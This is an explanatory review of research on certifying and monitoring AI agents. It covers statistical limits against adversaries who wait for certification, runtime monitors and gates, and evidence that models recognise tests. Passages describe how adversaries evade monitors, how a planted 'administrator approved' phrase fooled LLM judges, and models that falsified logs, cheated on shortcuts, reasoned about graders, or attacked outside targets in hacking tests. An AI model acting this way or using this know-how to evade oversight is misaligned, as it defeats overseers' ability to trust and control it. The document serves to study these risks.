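Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit for the case where someone deliberately exploits the certificate. An evaluator observes a system for some number of trials and then issues an irrevocable certificate. An adversary can interfere with the system throughout, but waits until the certificate is issued to do so. The adversary can be an outsider who influences what an agent reads, so the model itself doesn't have to be deceptive.

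Until the certificate arrives, nobody is interfering, and the evaluator's observations follow exactly the same probabilities as they would for a clean system. Any test that certifies clean systems therefore certifies this one equally often. The cost depends on four quantities:

- H is the number of tasks that the certificate permits without further inspection.
- p is the chance of a harmful event in each task if nobody interferes.
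- v is the chance of a harmful event in each task if the adversary interferes, with v greater than p.
- γ is the largest acceptable chance that the evaluator fails to certify a clean system.

The system receives its certificate with probability at least 1 − γ, and each of the H tasks that follow then adds v − p harmful events on average. So the adversary can cause an expected excess of at least:

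H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The formula has no term for the test, so using more trials, random questions or secret scoring doesn't change the bound as long as clean systems still pass at the required rate. Singh calculates that ruling out an event rate one percentage point above a reference of 45% would take about 22,900 trials on average, and the adversary could do just as much damage afterwards. Postponing the certificate doesn't help if it still permits H tasks. Refusing more clean systems lowers the bound, but the bound reaches zero only when the evaluator refuses every system.

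To check that the gap between v and p can be large, Singh tested 48 simulated banking agents that had passed their assessment, giving each the same four tasks with and without interference. With interference, the agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks. Without it, they broke no security rules in 191 tasks, and the remaining task timed out.

Hiding the moment of certification from the system probably helps, but an evaluator shouldn't count on it. Singh tested this with a language model acting as the adversary, which received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still going on. Its average estimate of the chance that certification had already happened was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run with these hints and 1.41 with meaningless ones. With full knowledge, it could have caused about four. Some outcomes were missing, and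 counting them all against the finding could reduce the advantage from the hints to zero.

### A monitor that can stop the system for good

The theorem assumes that nobody is watching after the certificate. Singh also works out what happens if somebody is. The monitor records whether each task ended in a harmful event. It starts from a reference rate p₀, which should be at least as high as the clean system's true rate p. It then considers H other rates, spread evenly between p₀ and 1. If K of the first t tasks were harmful, the monitor calculates this ratio for each rate r:

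(r / p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − r) / (1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

The ratio measures how much better the record fits r than p₀. When the average of the ratios reaches 1/α, the monitor stops the system permanently. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is then at most α, provided the clean system's rate never rises above p₀.

For a run of 1,000 tasks with p₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the average reaches 20. Harmful events in both of the first two tasks would raise it to about 37. After 500 tasks, the alarm would sound at 75 harmful events, compared with the 50 that the reference rate predicts. To avoid the alarm, an adversary therefore has to stay closer to the reference rate as the record grows.

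For runs of at least eight tasks, the expected excess over a clean system is at most:

(p₀ − p)H + √(½H [ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1

This holds even against an adversary who knows the rule and can see the current average, but it depends on the monitor considering many rates at once. A simpler monitor that compares the reference rate p₀ with a single high rate can miss a steady, moderate attack. For example, with a reference rate of 5% and an alternative of 50%, the evidence tends to move away from an alarm whenever the harm rate is below about 22%.

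For H = 1,000 tasks, p = p₀ = 0.1, v = 0.5 and γ = α = 0.05, the adversary can cause 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 380 excess events with the certificate alone. With the monitor, the limit is √(500 × (9.90 + 2.25)) + 1, or about 79. Both figures are in excess of the roughly 100 harmful events a clean system would cause over the same tasks.

| Tasks (H) | Excess an adversary can cause after a certificate alone | Upper limit on the excess with the monitor |
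|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 38 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 3,800 | 270 |

The excess after a certificate grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the monitor's limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number. The monitor is therefore most useful for long runs, and for ten tasks it gives no useful guarantee. Singh found the same pattern when replaying recorded runs. Over four tasks, the monitor would have reduced violations from 2.00 to 1.56 per run. In one set of eight-task runs, it would have reduced them from 1.72 to 1.58.

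The limit is cautious. In one case with 100 tasks and a reference rate of 22.5%, the best possible attack gained 13.73 excess events, well below the limit of 21.57. But a carelessly chosen reference rate can easily use up that margin. If the operator in the worked example set p₀ at 0.15 when the true rate was 0.1, the limit would rise from 79 to about 126.

### The live trial

Singh then ran the monitor against a live adversary, again a language model, in 48 matched sets of runs. In each run, a simulated banking agent received up to 24 tasks. The adversary decided before each task whether to interfere, and it could see the monitor's rule and current average. Violations fell from 12.00 per run without a monitor to 3.81 with one. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without interference.

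The number of tasks carried out also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21 per run, so part of the gain came from stopping work. Without the monitor, the agent committed one violation every two tasks, which would have meant about 6.1 violations over 12.21 tasks. By this rough calculation, stopping early accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 were probably avoided because the adversary was more cautious, since it interfered in 68% of tasks when it knew about the monitor and in 99% when there wasn't one.

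Whether this is a good trade depends on how important the work is. A bank would presumably accept losing half a day's work from an agent under attack. A hospital that relied on an agent to schedule urgent operations might not, unless staff could take over quickly.

### How much the argument proves

These theorems show what a test cannot rule out, but not that real models have hidden conditions or that anyone is waiting for a model to be certified before acting. In Singh's experiments, the experimenter installed the interference and gave the adversary its goal.

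The figure of 380 excess events applies only if such an adversary exists. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected excess is 3.8. Passing the test can't lower that chance, because a clean system and a system with a patient adversary are equally likely to pass. An evaluator would need other evidence to lower it, such as who can reach the agent's inputs, how the developer trained the model, or what a probe finds inside it.

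Santos-Grueiro (2026) similarly argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that when models can recognise tests, passing one shows only that a model behaves well under that test. Models that pass may behave differently elsewhere. To show this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation, but less reliably when the input only implied one. One purpose-built model can't show how common the problem is. Tests are still useful for finding particular failures and measuring how well a model handles known disturbances.

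The adversary also has to meet strict requirements. It must keep every observation looking as it would in a clean system, learn about the certificate or guess well, and keep its access afterwards. If a company blocks strangers' messages from reaching its email agent, outside attackers can't use that route, and the benefit is clear without statistics.

Monitoring requires, above all, trustworthy information about outcomes. In the live trial, an independent program checked the state of the simulated accounts after every task. But a company might never find out that its email agent had sent the payroll file to a stranger, and an unrecorded event doesn't count towards the alarm. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) suggests that evaluators add a source of information outside the evaluated system's control. For the email agent, this could be the mail server's log.

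Even accurate approval records can contain too little information to show whether a deployed system is safe. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each with one safe and one harmful deployment that had identical approval records. Nine decision rules that used only those records therefore gave the same answers for both members of every pair. Any such rule that declines to decide 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time for one member of the pair. Fresh data on outcomes distinguished safe from harmful in all 272 pairs after 20,000 attempted observations. But when Behera and Payal varied the difficulty, their monitor could reliably do this within 20,000 attempts in only four of 18 settings. The hardest cases involved small differences, rare groups and missing outcomes. If a group accounts for 2% of tasks and half its outcomes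 are missing, 20,000 attempts yield only 200 usable results for that group.

The harm done before the alarm must also be tolerable. That might be true of 79 clumsy drafts, but not of 79 leaked payroll files. Singh accepts that when the first violation is irreversible, detecting it afterwards can't replace a trusted constraint on the action itself.

The guarantee also covers only one run, which ends permanently at the first alarm. Operators will often want to restart a useful system after a quick look at what went wrong. If they haven't removed the cause, each restart gives the adversary a new allowance of harm.

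## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

Singh's monitor limits how much harm builds up over a long run, but it counts each harmful event only after it has happened. To prevent the first leak of a payroll file, a monitor must check each action before it takes effect. This check is easier than certification in one respect, because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next week.

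### Judging a run instead of predicting it

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given feature, unless every program has that feature or none does. For example, any program that only does calculations can be given a final instruction to email the payroll file to a stranger. It will then send the file only if the calculations finish. A procedure that could always tell whether such a program will send the file could therefore also tell whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

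Rice's theorem still allows useful predictions. Engineers can prove a lot about particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be easy to analyse. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can run almost any program that fits on its machine, so a certifier can't assume the agent will be easy to analyse.

A monitor has an advantage over analysis done before the program runs, because it only has to judge the run so far and the next proposed action. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) point out in *Edit Automata* that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more requirements than such analysis can.

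### What halting can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping it. Such a monitor must judge each run on its own steps, without knowing what the program will do later or might have done instead. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can make that run acceptable. Schneider proved that these monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so that any breach shows at a definite point in the run.

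One of Schneider's examples, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a certain file, suits the email agent well. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the payroll file. Messages go out as usual until it has, and after that the monitor halts the agent as soon as it tries to send one. This works regardless of how the agent reasons or what a stranger has told it.

A halting monitor can't enforce the requirement that the agent eventually answers every complaint. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still reply tomorrow, so the requirement is never definitely broken at any point. Halting the agent would only guarantee that the customer gets no answer. Adding a 24-hour deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a breach would then happen at a definite point, but the monitor still can't enforce it, since halting the agent doesn't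 stop the deadline from passing. So halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

Some requirements are about more than one run. Suppose the company wants its emails to reveal nothing about salaries. Whether an email reveals anything about them depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this will also block many harmless messages.

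Even the crude rule works only if the monitor covers every way of sending data. An agent might also get data out through a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web address with the data in it. Schneider warns that the people who write the rule have to find all such routes, and that the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Both are hard to ensure when the agent can run arbitrary commands on the same machine as the monitor.

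### Holding actions back

Many monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also drop actions or insert new ones. In their market example, a customer who takes apples must pay for them, either before or after taking them. If the customer takes the apples first, the monitor holds back that action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. A monitor with enough freedom to hold actions back can enforce any property of individual finite runs, because it can withhold every action until the run so far satisfies the property.

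A monitor loses this extra power if it has to let each acceptable action through before it considers the next one. It can then enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts what the program can do. A monitor can usually hold an email in an outbox until a manager approves it, but it can't hold a database query in the same way, because the agent needs the answer to choose its next step.

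Work done before release can extend what a monitor can enforce. Suppose a company wants every program to close its files before it exits. A halting monitor can't normally enforce this, because a program with an open file hasn't yet complied but still might. Ligatti and colleagues show that if developers have already inserted an instruction to close files at every exit, the monitor can safely let the program continue.

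An agent can also satisfy a monitor's rules without getting anything done. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) therefore separates two certificates, one for staying within safe conditions indefinitely and another for reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. An agent that stalls forever could earn the first certificate but not the second.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a well-developed way to keep a machine both safe and useful when they can't verify its main controller. They call it the Simplex architecture, and it works like this:

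1. An untrusted controller, which could be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor measures the state of the machine and works out where the command would take it before the next check.
3. If the machine would still be in a recoverable state, meaning one from which a simpler fallback controller could keep it safe, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

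A system's current state can be acceptable even when the system can no longer avoid a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but will. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes v²/(2 × 8), or about 125 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 4.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes about 130 metres from the wall.

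The guarantee holds because the car starts in a recoverable state, and at every check it either stays in one or the fallback takes over and keeps it safe. This argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, as Hobbs and colleagues note. A certificate based on tests of the controller would not cover its replacement.

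The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, it would need 500 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for a dry road would act far too late. The guarantee also depends on the fallback working. Engineers traditionally verify the fallback in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this step.

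### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The Simplex design is hard to transfer to an agent that can take on almost any office task. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, calls this an open question.

The first is a model of the world. We can calculate a car's stopping distance from physics, but no equation gives the consequences of emailing a supplier. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods for correcting a learned controller depend on knowing how its surroundings respond to its actions, which isn't known for language-model agents.

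There is also no complete definition of harm. Two aircraft are too close if they are less than a stated distance apart, but whether an email is defamatory or discloses something confidential depends on its meaning and on facts that may not be in the agent's records. Bensalem and colleagues add that designers can't list all the ways an agent might fail.

Finally, a monitor may have no safe fallback when it blocks an action. Stopping is usually fine for an agent that drafts emails, but if an agent is halfway through moving a company's files and has deleted some of the originals, stopping could leave the company worse off than letting it finish. *Soteria* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing monitors, which offer no verified way to recover after blocking an action. It proposes checking the whole plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. People first have to validate the rules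 by hand, though, and if the software can't fully verify a plan, it goes ahead with the best partly verified one, so the guarantee is weaker for plans that are hard to check.

Checking the plan first also can't account for facts that emerge later. Bensalem and colleagues imagine a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The plan may be acceptable when the robot sets off, but staff may then close Room 15 for a clinical procedure. They propose separate checks on the plan, the current surroundings and the robot's movements, each with its own probability of success. If each check fails at most 1% of the time, the combined system fails at most 3% of the time. But someone has to estimate those probabilities from tests or past runs, so rare failures and changing conditions are again a problem.

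Developers can supply all three missing pieces for a narrow agent. For a payments agent, the state could be the total it has transferred today, the harm could be exceeding a daily cap, and the fallback could be refusing further transfers. A monitor can then enforce the cap whatever the model does.

### Rules that need judgement

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate, a monitor that decides whether to allow each action before it happens, has to enforce three rules. The assistant must not exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, send anything after the user withdraws its access, or email personal data to an unapproved address.

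Ray first assumes that the gate always gets the facts right. The gate can then enforce a rule without interfering with permitted behaviour if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. The transfer limit and the withdrawal rule both qualify. The rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation doesn't, because the gate can't take back a payment once it has allowed it.

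A complicated rulebook can itself be hard to predict. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no general procedure can decide whether a rulebook will ever forbid anything, because such counters can imitate any program. Rules whose counters only go up, with each counter compared only to a fixed limit, avoid this problem and can still express spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

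Enforcing the ban on emailing personal data takes judgement, so the gate relies on a language model, which can be wrong. The information the model reads limits how far it can reduce missed violations without blocking more harmless actions. Adding more judges that read the same information can't overcome this limit, but giving them better information sometimes can.

Ray's certificate for such a gate sets an upper limit, δ, on the chance that a task of H steps includes a violation that gets through. The developer collects examples of violations, has the judge score them, and chooses a blocking threshold that keeps the average chance of missing a violation at or below δ/H per step. For a 20-step task and a 5% limit, this is 0.25% per step. Several conditions apply:

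- Violations in use must resemble the examples, in the sense that a statistician could swap them without changing the probabilities.
- The gate must act before the action takes effect.
- Nobody may tamper with what the judge reads.
- The limit is an average over many possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a worse gate.

A gate that blocks everything can also be certified. With n examples, the standard method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), even if the judge catches every one, so a rate of 0.25% needs at least 399 examples. Ray had 35 examples of attacks and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With 18 examples, the method couldn't certify a limit below 5.3%. When Ray set the limit at 5%, the gates built on all 23 judges blocked everything, and with so few examples they would have done so however good the judges were.

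The certificate's guarantee also depends on the condition about tampering. Ray added a short phrase to the text the judges read, saying that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. If an attacker could raise the miss rate by even five points at each of 20 steps, the certificate's upper limit on the chance of harm would rise from 5% to over 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

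Ray also ran an agent 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. A gate using a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but only by blocking 78% of the agent's tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate using a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 is too small to be confident that the gate helped. The agent was weak even without a gate, so a better agent and gate model might achieve a better balance between stopping attacks and completing tasks.

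Blocking an action can also change what the agent tries next. In 389 matched tasks, the smaller model's gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. Ray concludes that developers can't judge a gate from scores on recorded actions alone and must also run the agent with the gate switched on.

### Does a proof favour constant updating?

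*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, meaning every input designed to get around the rules. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a journal published the paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because only finitely many programs have length n or less.

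Suppose that, for some prompt x, a checker could verify a proof that no program shorter than n bits outputs x. Then a simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted such a proof, and output that x. The program would have to contain the number n, but even a billion takes only 30 binary digits. With n large enough, the program would be shorter than n bits and still output x, which contradicts the verified statement. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

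But these statements are about how short a program can produce a prompt, which has little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving any such statement, and a filter that blocks everything stops every adversarial prompt. So Vassilev's conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that the system must keep answering harmless requests and can distinguish them from harmful ones only by their meaning. With that assumption, the conclusion is very plausible. In Vassilev's example, either a historian or a thief could ask to be shown how people break the encryption used by banks.

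NIST announced the result as support for moving from a "one and done" approach to continuous monitoring and updating. There is a good case for updating guardrails, since attackers can keep reusing any prompt that works against a fixed set. But an updated set is still finite, so the proof applies to it too and can't show that updating is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how quickly attackers find new prompts, how quickly defenders respond, and how much damage a new prompt does in between.

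Vassilev accepts that updating won't completely solve the problem and aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This could work well against ordinary fraud, where criminals want a profit, but it is less reassuring if one success could be catastrophic and the attacker has a government's budget.

The approach NIST describes also includes limiting the damage from a successful attack, and a finite rule can be very effective at this. The ban on sending after reading the payroll file doesn't depend on understanding any prompt, so no wording can get around it as long as the monitor covers every way of sending. However, the ban also stops the agent from sending harmless messages.

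### Ninety real alarms among ten thousand

Monitors that rely on judgement also raise false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would, on average, catch 90 harmful actions a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

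| | Actions a day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If reviewers spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 105 of them working eight-hour days to find 90 harmful actions, and the monitor would miss another ten. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000. Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at this volume that rate would produce 40,000 false alarms a day.

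A second check can filter out most of the false alarms before they reach the reviewers. If it dismissed 99% of them and kept 95% of the real alarms, the reviewers would see about 100 false alarms and 85 real ones. It would dismiss fewer false alarms if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first check.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If it only blocks the action and the agent tries another way, the false alarms are a minor nuisance. If every alarm ends the whole task, a task of 50 harmless actions has about a 5% chance of being ended by a false alarm.

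### Whether the response comes in time

A correct alarm prevents harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

The table applies this to the email agent. The 30-minute review matches the one OpenAI uses for its internal coding agents, and the other times are invented.

| Situation | Irreversible after | Detect | Decide | Stop | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
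| Email leaves at once, and a monitor reviews the session afterwards | 1 second | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 second | No |
| Email waits 60 seconds, and software decides | 60 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | Yes |
| Email waits 60 seconds, and a person decides | 60 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 second | No |
| Deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days, and a person decides | 30 days | 1 day | 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes |

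People are often the slowest part of runtime control. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 that fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while its pilot was unconscious. The instructor's radio calls had no effect, and an automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. False alarms slow people further, because a real alarm may wait behind hundreds of false ones.

Operators can also give themselves more time by making actions easier to undo. If deleted files are kept for a month, operators have days rather than seconds to catch a harmful deletion, even with the same monitor. A gate that holds each action until it is approved prevents harm from starting during the review, but it makes every action take a little longer.

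Neither method works as well if the harm consists of many small steps that each look innocent. For example, an agent might leak salaries one line at a time, and much of the information may already have leaked by the time the pattern is clear enough to raise an alarm.

### Copies that the developer can't reach

All these results assume that the monitor is connected to the system and can stop it. Schneider explicitly requires control over the program. A developer can meet this requirement for a model on its own servers, but not for copies that other people run from downloaded weights. Even if the developer supplies a monitor with the weights, anyone who downloads them can switch it off.

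Other organisations may still have some control. A company that installs a downloaded model in its email agent can add its own gate, and has good reason to if a leak would harm it. A bank can enforce transfer limits on every customer's account without knowing which model, if any, is behind a payment. These controls protect particular accounts and systems, whoever built the agent.

Runtime checkpoints don't help when someone uses a private copy of a model for something that never passes through one, such as working out how to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer's last chance to prevent such harms is before it publishes the weights, so it has to decide whether to publish based on what tests can show by then.

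## Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A developer's tests can mislead if their tasks differ from those in real use or if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have measured both effects, and OpenAI has compared forecasts based on its tests with ChatGPT's later behaviour.

### Telling a test from real work

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked language models and people to say which were which. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at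 work than on chats.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2, a newer model, transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was a test. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of OpenAI's tests and mistook 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations for tests, which implies an AUC of at least 0.94. This doesn't prove that models are now better than people at recognising tests, because the transcripts were different and many contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

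### What a model writes and what it computes

A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. To check, developers usually look at the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A second model reads this and flags any remark about being tested. Williams and colleagues flagged remarks about alignment testing in 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs in tests for scheming (deliberately deceiving the people in charge), 1.2% of its runs in tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and 0.018% of its real conversations. Yet GPT-5.2 had recognised practically all of these tests when asked.

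The rate is much higher in some newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra behaved well in Apollo's tests. In one, it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

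The true rate of awareness could be even higher, because Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors did, as the news site Transformer points out.

Training can also change how often a model mentions being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which o3, an earlier reasoning model, mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% as it learned to solve hard problems. This happened before any safety training. Some alignment training at least doubled awareness of being tested, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

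Later training sometimes made "metagaming", or reasoning about graders and overseers, nearly disappear from what a model wrote. In an OpenAI test of whether a model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of o3's problem-solving training and its release, while falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest or only to stop writing about being watched, and OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which.

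Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% excludes cases in which the model recognised the test but the readings showed no influence on its actions. The post mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

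A model's written reasoning can indicate that it suspects a test when its activations do not, and the reverse can also happen. In three kinds of extreme scenario, including one that invited it to attempt blackmail, Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic expected that the model had also noticed in the runs where it didn't say so, because the scenarios were so similar, and withheld the full results. A model can also mention a suspicion and then ignore it, and activations could reflect the exam-like format of a question without affecting the answer.

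### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this experiment on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, which took the shortcut in 53% of runs, down from 57%.

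The post calls the result very tentative. It covers one task and one added line, which the author chose because it seemed the most revealing. But the result matters for certification. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models across a benchmark of such traps, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for the next best model. Yet when the author gave it an ordinary coding task with accidental flaws in the scoring, it exploited them. The benchmark may therefore partly measure how well the model recognises traps.

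The 34% could also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose it suspected a test in half of the runs without the added line and cheated in 7% of that half. An overall rate of 34% would then mean it cheated in 61% of the other half.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" in June 2026. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) also found a limited effect.

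These results don't necessarily conflict. The two Fable models show that the effect can change a lot from one version to the next, and it probably depends on the task too. A model has little reason to behave differently in a test if the task gives it no incentive to misbehave, so an average over many ordinary tasks can hide a large effect on a few. Finding no difference can also mean either that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or that it had already recognised the test and telling it added nothing.

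Removing the model's awareness that it is being tested avoids that ambiguity. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They first trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. The model also learned that a certain cue always meant a test. The researchers then added a "steering vector" to the model's activations, a fixed set of numbers chosen to make it treat the situation as real. The model went back to behaving as it did in use, even with the cue present. They had computed the vector from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing what the training had hidden. But type hints are harmless and the researchers had trained the habit in deliberately, so the experiment can't show how well steering would uncover a dangerous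 habit that a model had picked up on its own.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 found out that scoring too well would prevent its release. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%, between the end of o3's problem-solving training and its release.

A test can also exaggerate the danger if the model recognises that it is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra tried to attack outside targets, for example by inserting malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.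 If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises that a target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something out of bounds.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in 100,000

When failures are too rare to show up in a test, the rule of three gives every failure-free result the same weight. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring how close it came to producing a failure.

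A prompt that a model refuses today might succeed once in 10,000 tries, because models choose their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues call that chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a test, take the ten highest values and fit this curve:

−ln p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and the constants C and k come from the fit. For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is:

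| Prompts | −ln p | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

The developer would have tested only the first 1,000 prompts and might not have seen a single failure.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to make a model explain how to produce that substance. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests of worst-prompt forecasts, the method underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 34% of the time.

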